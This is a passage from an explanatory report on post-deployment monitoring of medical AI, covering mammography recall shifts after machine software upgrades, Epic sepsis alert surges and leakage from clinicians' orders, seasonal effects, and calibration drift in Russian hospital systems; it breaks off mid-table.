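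The researchers could look for such evidence because they included only X-rays that already had a radiology report and hid those reports from the readers. Comparing the accepted outputs with the reports would show whether readers in later sessions accepted more outputs that conflicted with the reports. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), its guidance for hospitals, the Royal College of Radiologists recommends both tracking disagreement and auditing the AI against a reference standard, preferably pathology or the patient's final outcome, with a radiologist's report as a fallback.

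The same caution applies to any chart alarm. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a study of newborns' health scores, advises checking the data for errors before looking for any other cause. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using CUSUM charts to track clinicians' disagreements with an AI that grades other AI systems. An alarm would prompt a review of the case mix and the grading criteria as well as both AI systems.

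### The data that site 2 lost

All the results on images and AI outputs come from site 1, because the platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days and the researchers extracted site 2's data later than that. Agreement rose at site 2, so they could not check whether changes in the images or the AI's outputs explained the rise. If the tools had reported fewer findings in the later cases, for example, readers would have had less to disagree with and would probably have accepted the AI's output more often.

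Keeping data for thirty days was too short for this kind of monitoring, since the reader sessions alone lasted three months. Slow drift and patients' outcomes may take even longer to appear. Luis and colleagues recommend longer retention, automatic exports and storing the monitoring results with the hospital's other clinical risk records. To recalculate a CUSUM later, a hospital needs each case's date, AI output and expected probability, plus the software version and alarm limit in use at the time. These records take up much less space than the X-rays, so a hospital could keep them for years even if it deletes the platform's copies of the images.

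## Breast screening in Scotland: a mammography software upgrade tripled the AI's recall rate

Researchers studying breast screening in north-east Scotland could date the change in their images. This gave them a clearer answer than in the chest X-ray pilot, where the researchers could not tell whether the images had changed or the alarms had occurred by chance. The University of Glasgow's *Can AI support breast cancer screening?* summarises the Scottish work, which Clarisse de Vries led and published in 2023. The team ran a commercial AI tool called Mia on stored mammograms (breast X-rays) from 55,916 women who had attended routine screening between April 2016 and March 2019. The readers had made their decisions years earlier without AI, so the tool affected nobody's care.

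The NHS invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two readers examine the images, a third settles disagreements, and the service recalls a woman for more tests if something looks suspicious. In these three years it recalled 5.0% of the women.

### A threshold that didn't fit the machines

Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1 and recommends recall if the score reaches a threshold. At the preset threshold of 0.1117, it would have recalled 48.3% of the 45,444 women in the main analysis.

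Mia ranked women by risk well, but its threshold was wrong for this service. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random woman with cancer above a random woman without cancer, was 0.95. The service used five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines, and nobody had evaluated Mia on that model before. Its developer, Kheiron, had calibrated it on several other machines, including an older Hologic model. Kheiron then set new thresholds using a separate sample of the service's screenings.

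| | Preset threshold | Local thresholds | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 21,929 (48.3%) | 5,896 (13.0%) | 2,446 (5.4%) |
| Screen-detected cancers flagged | 298 of 303 | 277 of 303 | 261 of 303 |
| False alarms per cancer flagged | 73 | 20 | 8 |

With the local thresholds, Mia recalled about 16,000 fewer women and flagged 21 fewer cancers. It still recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader.

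With the local thresholds, Mia also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers (34.1%), which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. A tool that flagged 13% of women at random would have flagged about 18. But a flag doesn't guarantee an earlier diagnosis. When the clinical team reviewed the original mammograms, they could see no lesion in 56 of the 138 cases. Mia had flagged 15 of those 56, but further tests might not have found the cancers.

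### Four upgrades on different dates

Kheiron had first set a single local threshold of 0.2938. When the researchers plotted monthly recalls at that threshold, they saw a jump on four of the five machines, each at a different time. The technical information stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, kept the old version throughout.

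With version 1.7 of the mammography software, Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2%. With version 1.8, it was between 23.8% and 38.6%, although Mia itself had not changed. A new season or a change in the women attending should have affected all the machines at once, so the staggered upgrade dates are strong evidence that the upgrade was responsible. The first human reader's recall rate fell only slightly, from 5.5% to 4.9%, and their sensitivity rose slightly.

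### How a small shift in scores triples the flags

The upgrade included several enhancements that could have altered the images, and the researchers didn't establish which one raised the recall rate. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), a team that included Kheiron staff, simulated a similar effect in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. When they sharpened the mammograms partway through a simulated stream of patients, the balance between their own model's sensitivity and specificity changed abruptly.

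An AI model calculates its score from the pixel values, so new image processing can raise or lower most scores even though a person would still see the same breast in the sharper picture. The change may barely affect how the women rank by score. Suppose 1,000 women attend screening, ten of them have cancer, and an upgrade adds 0.1 to every score.

| Score before | Score after | Women | With cancer |
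|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Below 0.2 | 400 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 300 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 200 | 1 |
| 0.3 or more | 0.4 or more | 100 | 9 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the AI flags 100 women before the upgrade and 300 after it, catching one more cancer and raising 199 more false alarms. Flags triple because, before the upgrade, twice as many women score just below the threshold as above it. The upgrade doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same, and a hospital that checked only the AUROC would find nothing wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.4 brings back the original 100 flags.

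Kheiron did much the same for the Scottish machines, setting thresholds of 0.2712 for version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8, which together produced the 13.0% recall rate. Few of the women screened after the upgrade had cancer, so the researchers gave Kheiron 35 additional cancer cases from one of the upgraded machines. At this service's rate of eight cancers per 1,000 women, finding 35 takes more than 4,000 screenings, so a hospital could not reset a threshold this way in the first weeks after an upgrade.

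### What a hospital watching agreement would have seen

Suppose a reader recalls 50 women in every 1,000, and the AI's flags rise from 100 to 300. Even if the AI flags everyone the reader recalls, the agreement rate falls from 95% to 75% and flag acceptance from 50% to 17%. As with a fall in prevalence, the hospital could mistake these drops for readers' loss of trust in the tool, or conclude that the tool had got worse at recognising cancer.

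The staggered upgrades would have made this harder to diagnose. If each of four machines handled a quarter of the women, the hospital's overall agreement rate would have dropped by about 5 percentage points with each upgrade. On a quarterly chart, that could look like readers gradually losing confidence in the AI. If readers had started to accept the additional flags, agreement would have fallen less, but more healthy women would have been recalled for tests.

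Plotting the AI's flag rate separately for each machine would have shown the problem in about a week. A tool that normally flags 10% of women should flag about ten in 100, give or take three, so thirty would be far outside the expected range. This check doesn't require the readers' decisions or any diagnoses, but the hospital has to record each machine's software version to find the cause.

Equipment can also make an AI flag too few women, and its agreement with clinicians is then misleading. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran another commercial tool on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine. At the same threshold, it flagged 23.5% of women on the Siemens machines, 22.7% on the GE machines and 5.0% on the Philips machines. It missed 12 of the 33 screen-detected cancers on the Philips machines, compared with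 four of 82 on the other two makes.

The programme recalled 3.7% of the women examined on the Philips machines, and the AI flagged 5.0%. The two can therefore have disagreed on at most 8.7% of the women, so they agreed on at least 91%. The corresponding rates for the other two makes imply agreement no higher than about 80%. A hospital that ranked its machines by agreement would have put the Philips machines first.

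Setting a separate threshold for each make of machine cut the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% overall. The tool still missed eight of the 33 cancers on the Philips machines. A company executive said the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the missed cancers. Blum and colleagues suggest that some equipment may be unsuitable for AI. They chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same mammograms, so the benefit would probably be smaller for new patients.

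### Resetting a threshold before the diagnoses arrive

Roschewitz and colleagues propose a correction that needs no diagnoses. Their software collects scores from the changed machine and converts each one to the score at the same percentile in a reference period. A score at the 90th percentile after the upgrade thus becomes the score that used to mark the 90th percentile. In their tests, the correction needed only about 250 examinations from the changed machine, which many screening sites could collect within days.

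This assumes that cancer is about as common as before. If screening resumed after a long interruption and more women really did have cancer, the method would attribute some of their high scores to the equipment and lower them. It also can't help when the AI has become worse at ranking patients. The researchers suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so staff can look for other causes. A hospital would also need the regulator's agreement before letting software adjust a medical device this way.

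In London, Google's researchers tried a simpler method (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). They had already found that, in stored images from five NHS services, Google's AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions, the mammography machine used in Scotland, and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. They then ran the AI in shadow mode at 12 screening sites, with thresholds based on older images. After about two weeks they compared its recall rate with the first reader's and raised the thresholds, aiming for a gap of no more than 2 percentage points.

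| | AI, first threshold | First reader, same weeks | AI, new threshold | First reader, same weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The adjustment worked at one service and fell well short at the other. Unlike in Scotland, there was no single cause. Kelly and colleagues point to newer machines, readers who had become more selective in the eight years since the older images were taken, and differences in the women attending. Recall rates also varied a lot from week to week, so two weeks is a short period for setting a threshold. Bringing the AI's recall rate closer to the readers' doesn't show how many cancers the new threshold misses, and the whole trial run included only 73 screen-detected cancers.

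### When the AI itself changes

An update to the AI can also change its scores, and a hospital can test for this by running both versions on the same stored images. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara this way on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Transpara scores examinations from 1 to 10, where 10 means high risk.

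| Examinations scored 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 11,963 (10.1%) | 12,605 (10.7%) |
| Screen-detected cancers | 642 of 737 (87.1%) | 689 of 737 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancers | 90 of 200 (45.0%) | 89 of 200 (44.5%) |
| Women recalled with no cancer found | 774 of 3,071 (25.2%) | 963 of 3,071 (31.4%) |

With the new version, 47 more screen-detected cancers scored 10, and there were about 14 additional high scores for each of them. However, 11 screen-detected cancers lost their score of 10, including three that both radiologists had found suspicious. Among the interval cancers, 23 gained a score of 10 and 24 lost one, so the total fell by only one even though almost a quarter changed category.

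If a score of 10 counts as a flag, the update would have lowered agreement with the radiologists only slightly, from 89.0% to 88.9%. The radiologists, who did not use AI, had recalled women after 3,808 of the examinations. Version 1.7 gave a 10 to 37% of these examinations and version 2.1 to 43%, a net gain of 236, but false alarms by the radiologists account for 189 of the 236. The new version also gave a 10 to 406 more examinations that had not led to a recall, which outweighed the gain in agreement. Larsen and colleagues used images from only one make of machine, so the effect of the update could differ elsewhere.

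They cite one earlier comparison of successive versions, in which British researchers ran two versions of another tool, Lunit Insight MMG, on 600 cases. The cases came from PERFORMS, a British quality-assurance scheme that regularly tests NHS readers on difficult mammograms with known diagnoses. The AUROC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity was 87.4% and 88.2% respectively, compared with 79.0% for the human readers, who may recall more people in a test than at work.

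A test like this takes far less time than a trial, and a hospital could require one before accepting an update. The test can't predict how many women the new version will flag, because cancers are much more common in the test set than in ordinary screening. It also can't detect a change in a hospital's machines, since the test images stay the same. To detect such a change, the hospital needs to keep the AI version fixed and compare recent images with older ones.

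### What UK trials have done about equipment changes

When the Scottish service tested Mia on current patients in 2023, it paused all hardware and software changes to its mammography machines throughout the study. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 10,889 women. Kheiron had advised recalibrating first, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the team reused thresholds derived from the earlier images.

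Mia recommended recall for 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in the first study. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation or a change in the mammography machines' software before the study began may explain the increase. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, because the difference is more than four times its standard error. The machines' software had moved to version 1.10 and Mia had moved from version 2 to version 3, so it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

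The trial also shows that a tool can be valuable even when clinicians reject most of its flags. Senior readers reviewed 1,345 women whom Mia had flagged and the normal double reading had not recalled. They accepted only 55 of these flags (4.1%), but 11 of the 55 women had cancer, which raised the number of cancers detected by 10.4%. In more than half of the rejections, the readers' reason was that the area looked much the same on the woman's earlier mammograms, which Mia doesn't take into account.

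Pausing upgrades is feasible for a study lasting several months but hardly for routine screening. The University of Glasgow notes that the UK National Screening Committee does not recommend AI in the breast screening programme. A much larger trial, EDITH, is meant to supply the missing evidence. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, with enrolment from May 2026 to November 2028. Towards the end of the trial, the researchers will compare the AI tools on each make of mammography machine. They also aim to develop a monitoring method for national use.

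EDITH assigns whole clinic days at random to ordinary double reading or to one of two ways of using AI. This could help reveal the effects of an upgrade during the trial. If new machine software made an AI flag too many women, more cases would go to a third reader on the AI days but not on the ordinary ones.

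## Sepsis alerts in US hospitals: changes in patients, season and treatment

The patients in US hospitals changed in spring 2020, and within weeks the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool that warns of sepsis, was raising far more alerts. The tool is made by Epic Systems, a medical record software company. Its original version, released in 2018, is a logistic regression. It multiplies items in the patient's record by fixed weights, adds them up and produces a new score from 0 to 100 several times an hour.

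### More alerts from fewer patients

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They used an alert threshold of 6 at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
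|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before and the third week after, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts came from hospitals cancelling elective surgery, which removed many patients who were unlikely to trigger one. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert and nothing else had changed, the same 953 daily alerts among 6,634 patients would have given a share of 14%. The rest of the rise, to 21%, came from about 410 additional alerts a day among patients who were sicker or had a different illness.

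In the first week after the first case, the share rose even though the number of alerts fell slightly. A hospital that tracked only the share would have noticed a problem a week earlier than one that tracked only the count, and before nurses had any extra work. The share generally rose at larger hospitals, but results were mixed at smaller ones.

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported that there were too many. According to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, co-written by the chair of the hospital committee that made the decision, the alerts were "spurious" because the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

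This can happen without any fault in the software. Suppose that 100 patients a week have a fever and fast breathing, and 30 of them have bacterial sepsis. Then 100 patients with COVID-19 arrive with the same signs, and five of them also have bacterial sepsis. The model gives all 200 patients the same score, so alerts double, but the share with bacterial sepsis falls from 30% to 17.5%. The same signs are now more often caused by another illness, which is an example of concept shift.

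It is less clear whether the extra alerts were wrong. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they note that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave died or needed intensive care. An alert could therefore have correctly identified a patient in danger, even if the hospital's response, designed for bacterial sepsis, was unsuitable. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well with and without COVID-19, despite the large difference in alerts. If so, a higher alert threshold might have been enough, though nobody could have known that in the third week.

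Workload is the stronger argument for the pause. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote both the alert study and the letter on dataset shift, says in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts. Counting alerts can reveal the problem within days, as with the mammography flags in Scotland.

### What studies show about season

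A smaller version of the same change happens every winter. *Seasonal dynamics and prognostic determinants of respiratory failure in critically ill adults* covers 36 months of admissions to emergency intensive care units in northern China. Admissions for respiratory failure were about 20% above the annual average in January and 20% below it in August. A sepsis tool would probably raise more alerts during winters like these.

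Few studies measure how season affects a deployed tool, and fewer still separate its effect from that of other changes. Two recent evaluations of the revised Epic model come closest. This version, which Epic released in 2022, combines many decision trees, and each health system trains it on its own records. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran it in shadow mode at the nine Mass General Brigham hospitals and calculated its AUROC every week from mid-March to the end of August 2024. They found no drift, but the period includes almost no winter. The hospitals had trained their copy on records from January to May 2023, and it still worked in June, July and August, which the training data left out.

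The other evaluation, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covers different months at different sites. The AUROC was 0.82 at Michigan between November and March, and 0.90 at Emory Healthcare in August and September. This difference doesn't show that the model does worse in winter, because the Michigan data come from one academic referral centre and the Emory data from six academic and community hospitals, so the patients would have differed in any season. A monthly breakdown of data from the other two health systems, which each supplied more than a year of data, would be more useful for detecting seasonal changes.

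If winter patients are sicker, that could explain a winter decline in AUROC, even if the model performs as before on each kind of patient. Dutta and colleagues found that the model was best at predicting sepsis within eight hours in the emergency department (AUROC 0.90), worse on ordinary wards (0.82) and worst in intensive care (0.76), where most patients already look seriously ill. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a similar pattern across nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

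Studies of methods that don't use AI show that seasonal effects can be large and can vary by disease. *Cepheid Xpert® Flu/RSV and Seegene Allplex™ RP1 show high diagnostic agreement* compared two laboratory tests for respiratory viruses. Outside the influenza season, one test detected 31 of the 32 respiratory syncytial virus infections that the other found, but during the season it detected only 11 of 22. For influenza A, it detected about 95% in both periods. *Validating International Classification of Disease 10th Revision algorithms* used hospital diagnosis codes to identify influenza admissions. Specificity was at least 98% in every month, but sensitivity and the share of identified cases that were really influenza both fell in November and May. Lower prevalence can explain the fall in that share, but it doesn't by itself explain the fall in sensitivity.

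None of these studies measured whether clinicians accept more or fewer alerts in winter.

### Comparing January with July

Suppose a hospital records these rates of flag acceptance.

| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 40% | 30% |
| Second year | 36% | 26% |

A manager who compared the first January with the first July would report a drop of 10 percentage points in six months. Six months later, the same manager would report a recovery of 6 points. Both reports would mix two separate changes:

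July rate − January rate = half a year of trend + summer–winter difference + chance

With only the first year's data, the hospital cannot tell how much of the drop is a trend and how much is seasonal. If it were all a trend, acceptance would reach 20% by the next January, and if it were all seasonal, acceptance would return to 40%. The actual figure of 36% suggests a decline of 4 points a year, plus a seasonal difference of 8 points between January and July. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier gives the 4-point decline directly, because the seasonal difference cancels out.

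Comparing the same time of year in two different years also removes the effect of anything else that recurs annually. For example, US teaching hospitals take on new resident doctors each July, who may respond to alerts differently from their predecessors. But the comparison assumes that the two years had similar winters and that the hospital kept the same software and threshold. Influenza may peak in December one year and February the next. Comparing April 2020 with April 2019 would have removed the ordinary effect of spring but not the effect of COVID-19.

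One year of data can't establish a seasonal pattern, because anything unusual about the only January will look like an effect of winter. Monthly counts also vary by chance. The Chinese units admitted between 34 and 62 patients with respiratory failure a month. If a hospital expects 48 such patients in a month, chance will typically move the count by about seven, or 14%, which is not much smaller than the 20% January effect. Averaging three Januaries reduces the chance variation to about 8%.

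*dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for detecting shifts in medical data, recommends measuring performance separately by season and considering seasonal thresholds if the same decline keeps recurring. A hospital that sets a winter threshold after a single winter might be adjusting for an outbreak that won't return.

Developers' own tests may not reveal such changes either. In *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2022) found that the usual method of testing a model on patients drawn at random from the whole study period tends to overstate its performance on future patients. In national data on COVID-19 deaths, tree-based models outperformed logistic regression for about seven months after training and then fell behind. The revised Epic model is also tree-based, and the 2026 evaluation by Wong and colleagues began as soon as each site introduced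 it, so the results may not reflect its later performance. However, its performance may last longer than that of the COVID-19 models. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.89 on patients seen roughly ten to fifteen months after the training data ended.

### When a successful alert counts as false

Clinicians' responses to alerts can also change a tool's measured accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis unless someone intervenes, and the tool raises alerts for 60 of them and for 140 others. In the second column below, clinicians act on the alerts, and early treatment prevents sepsis in 30 of the 60. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts followed by sepsis.

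| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Treatment prevents half of the flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, then sepsis | 60 | 30 |
| Alert, no sepsis | 140 | 170 |
| No alert, then sepsis | 40 | 40 |
| No alert, no sepsis | 760 | 760 |
| PPV | 30% | 15% |
| Measured sensitivity | 60% | 43% |

The tool raises the same 200 alerts in both columns, but in the second, 30 patients avoid sepsis. Its PPV halves because each prevented case counts as a false alarm. If clinicians at first ignore most alerts and later learn to act on them, the hospital will see acceptance rise while accuracy appears to fall, which looks just like automation bias. A model retrained on these records would underestimate the danger of the warning signs. The size of this effect is hard to measure in practice because the record of a patient whose sepsis was prevented looks like that of a patient who was never going to develop it.

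Alerts can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. Under the widely used Sepsis-3 definition, a patient has sepsis if their organs are failing and clinicians suspect an infection. Researchers usually infer that suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, and the alert then counts as a correct prediction.

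Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. Inflation is less likely because sepsis rates stayed at historical levels after the new model arrived, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the original version. But prevented cases could have offset wrongly labelled ones in those rates. The shadow-mode results from Mass General Brigham offer a rough check, since clinicians there never saw the scores. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, PPV was 20%, within the 13% to 26% that Wong and colleagues found with live alerts. A large distortion therefore seems unlikely, although the hospitals differ in other ways.

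A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. If a high predicted risk of death leads clinicians to withhold treatment, more of those patients will die, and the model will look accurate. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues therefore argue for judging such models by their effects on decisions and patients' outcomes as well as by their accuracy.

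### When the score follows the clinicians

A medical record shows what clinicians suspect as well as how ill the patient is. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models using only administrative data and records of staff activity, with no test results, vital signs or notes, came close to the published performance of models that used the full record. A sepsis score may likewise rise because a doctor has ordered a blood culture, in which case the doctor learns nothing new from the alert.

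Kamran and colleagues tested the original Epic model for this at Michigan, using 77,582 hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis. They took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to assess possible sepsis) as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

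| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the model gave no useful warning before clinicians acted. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found similar results in two county emergency departments, where the median warning time was zero minutes.

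Prediction is also harder earlier in a stay, so the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 can't all be attributed to the model's dependence on clinicians' suspicions. At the time of the first order, the record held a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. For comparison, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. The simple model lost 0.09 and the Epic model 0.15, so more than half of the Epic model's loss may have come from the harder task.

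The fall from 0.87 to 0.62 has a similar problem. The researchers used each patient's highest score, and patients with sepsis stayed in hospital for a median of 268 hours, compared with 86 for the others. Sepsis patients therefore had about three times as long to reach a high score when every score was counted, but a median of just five hours when the researchers counted only scores from before the patients met the sepsis criteria.

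Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had published evidence that the model benefits patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). Dutta and colleagues mention one such study, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alerts began. But that study identified sepsis from billing codes, and greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate without preventing any deaths.

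A model that relies on orders will also behave differently when ordering habits change. If a hospital starts testing lactate in everyone who arrives with a fever, a lactate order no longer indicates that a doctor is worried, and the model may become less accurate. If doctors order tests sooner in the influenza season, scores may rise for that reason alone.

### Does the revised model give earlier warning?

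Wong and colleagues evaluated the revised model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For patients with sepsis, they first counted all scores given before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, then only those given before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
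| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The revised model's AUROC falls by only 0.01 to 0.03, so it seems much better than the original at identifying patients before clinicians act. When it correctly identified sepsis, it typically crossed the threshold between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first order. But these results exclude patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan, these patients made up almost a third of sepsis cases.

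The results from Mass General Brigham are harder to interpret. Using only scores from before a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics made no difference under the Sepsis-3 definition, but using only scores from before the first lactate order cut the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. However, the average PPV across all thresholds rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which a worse model would not normally produce. A likely explanation is that the lactate analysis kept a sicker group of patients, in whom sepsis was more common and harder to tell apart from other illnesses. Yang and colleagues warn that such a cut-off changes which patients and scores remain, so the difference in performance can't be read as the contribution of clinicians' judgement.

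Warning times also depend on the point they are measured from. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms, Dutta and colleagues found a median warning of 3.4 hours before patients met the criteria. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. An alert 3.4 hours before onset could come after a clinician would have decided to treat. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case for a study than on a busy ward, so the real gap is probably smaller.

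Hospitals also need to use the same unit of analysis, either patients or individual scores, in every period. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the revised model when each patient counts once and 0.62 when each score counts separately. PPV was 14.5% by the first method and 4% by the second. If a hospital switched from the first method to the second between two reports, its tool would seem to be failing even if its performance had not changed.

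### Proposed corrections and what they assume

Ignoring scores after the first relevant order is the simplest correction, but it assumes that clinicians first suspect sepsis when they place that order. A worried nurse may check vital signs more often before anyone orders a test, and those extra checks can still affect the score. Clinicians may also order a routine screening test without suspecting sepsis. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the marker of suspicion in advance, stating how to handle routine orders and patients with no orders, and repeating the analysis with other markers. They also suggest comparing similar patients over the same prediction period where possible.

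To test the stronger claim that a model recognised a change before clinicians did, they propose an independent review. Reviewers see only what the record contained at a given time, without the model's score or the patient's later outcome, and decide whether the patient had departed from the expected course. If the reviewers say no at 06:00 and yes at 12:00, and the first clinical order came at 18:00, an alert at 14:00 would be evidence that the model recognised the change four hours before the order. An alert at 05:00 would be a prediction of something not yet visible, and one at 09:00 could be either. This works only if reviewers agree reasonably well, and it takes so much effort that a hospital would probably review only a sample of patients.

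Neither method measures how many cases the alerts prevented. To measure that, a hospital needs a randomly chosen comparison group whose clinicians don't see the alerts, as in Penda's rollout in Nairobi. It can then calculate the tool's accuracy in that group and compare patients' outcomes between the two groups. Wong and colleagues thought it would be ideal to run both versions of the Epic model in shadow mode, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care and could not switch them off.

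## Four AI systems in one Russian hospital organisation: calibration changed before ranking did

Most of the Epic evaluations relied on the AUROC, which measures how well a tool ranks patients but not whether its predicted risks are accurate (calibration). *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) tracked both for four AI systems at a large Russian healthcare organisation. The study followed each system for 18 to 24 months after launch, during which nobody retrained the systems or changed their thresholds. In three of the four, the predicted risks became unreliable before the ranking got much worse.

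| System | What it predicts | Predictions | Patients | Outcome known after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1,240,000 | 105,000 | 1 to 3 days |
| B | Sepsis in the next 6 to 12 hours | 410,000 | 26,000 | 3 to 14 days |
| C | A diagnosis in specialist outpatient clinics | 96,000 | 74,000 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| D | An adverse outcome within 30 days of a CT or MRI scan | 68,000 | 55,000 | 7 to 30 days |

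### Calibration slope and intercept

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the frequencies observed. If a tool gives 100 patients a risk of 10%, about ten of them should have the outcome. Two numbers summarise the mismatch:

log odds of the outcome = intercept + slope × log odds of the stated risk

The odds are the risk divided by 1 minus the risk. A perfectly calibrated tool has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A negative intercept lowers everyone's odds by the same factor, so the stated risks are too high. A slope below 1 means the stated risks are too low for low-risk patients and too high for high-risk ones. The table shows what patients' actual risks would be with values like those System A reached.

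| Stated risk | Intercept −0.36, slope 1 | Intercept 0, slope 0.71 | Intercept −0.36, slope 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 17.4% | 12.8% |
| 50% | 41% | 50% | 41% |
| 80% | 74% | 73% | 65% |

The patients stay in the same order in every column, so the AUROC can't reveal the error, as with the mammography scores in Scotland. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example from a model of ovarian cancer risk. Dividing all the model's predictions by 100 would put even a woman at extremely high risk below the threshold for advanced surgery.

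Smaller errors matter too. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models of heart disease risk that researchers tested on two million people in Britain. Their AUROCs were nearly identical, at 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other, which overestimated risk, selected 206.

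### What happened after launch

Each cell below gives the value at validation before launch, then in the first six months of use, then in the later months.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
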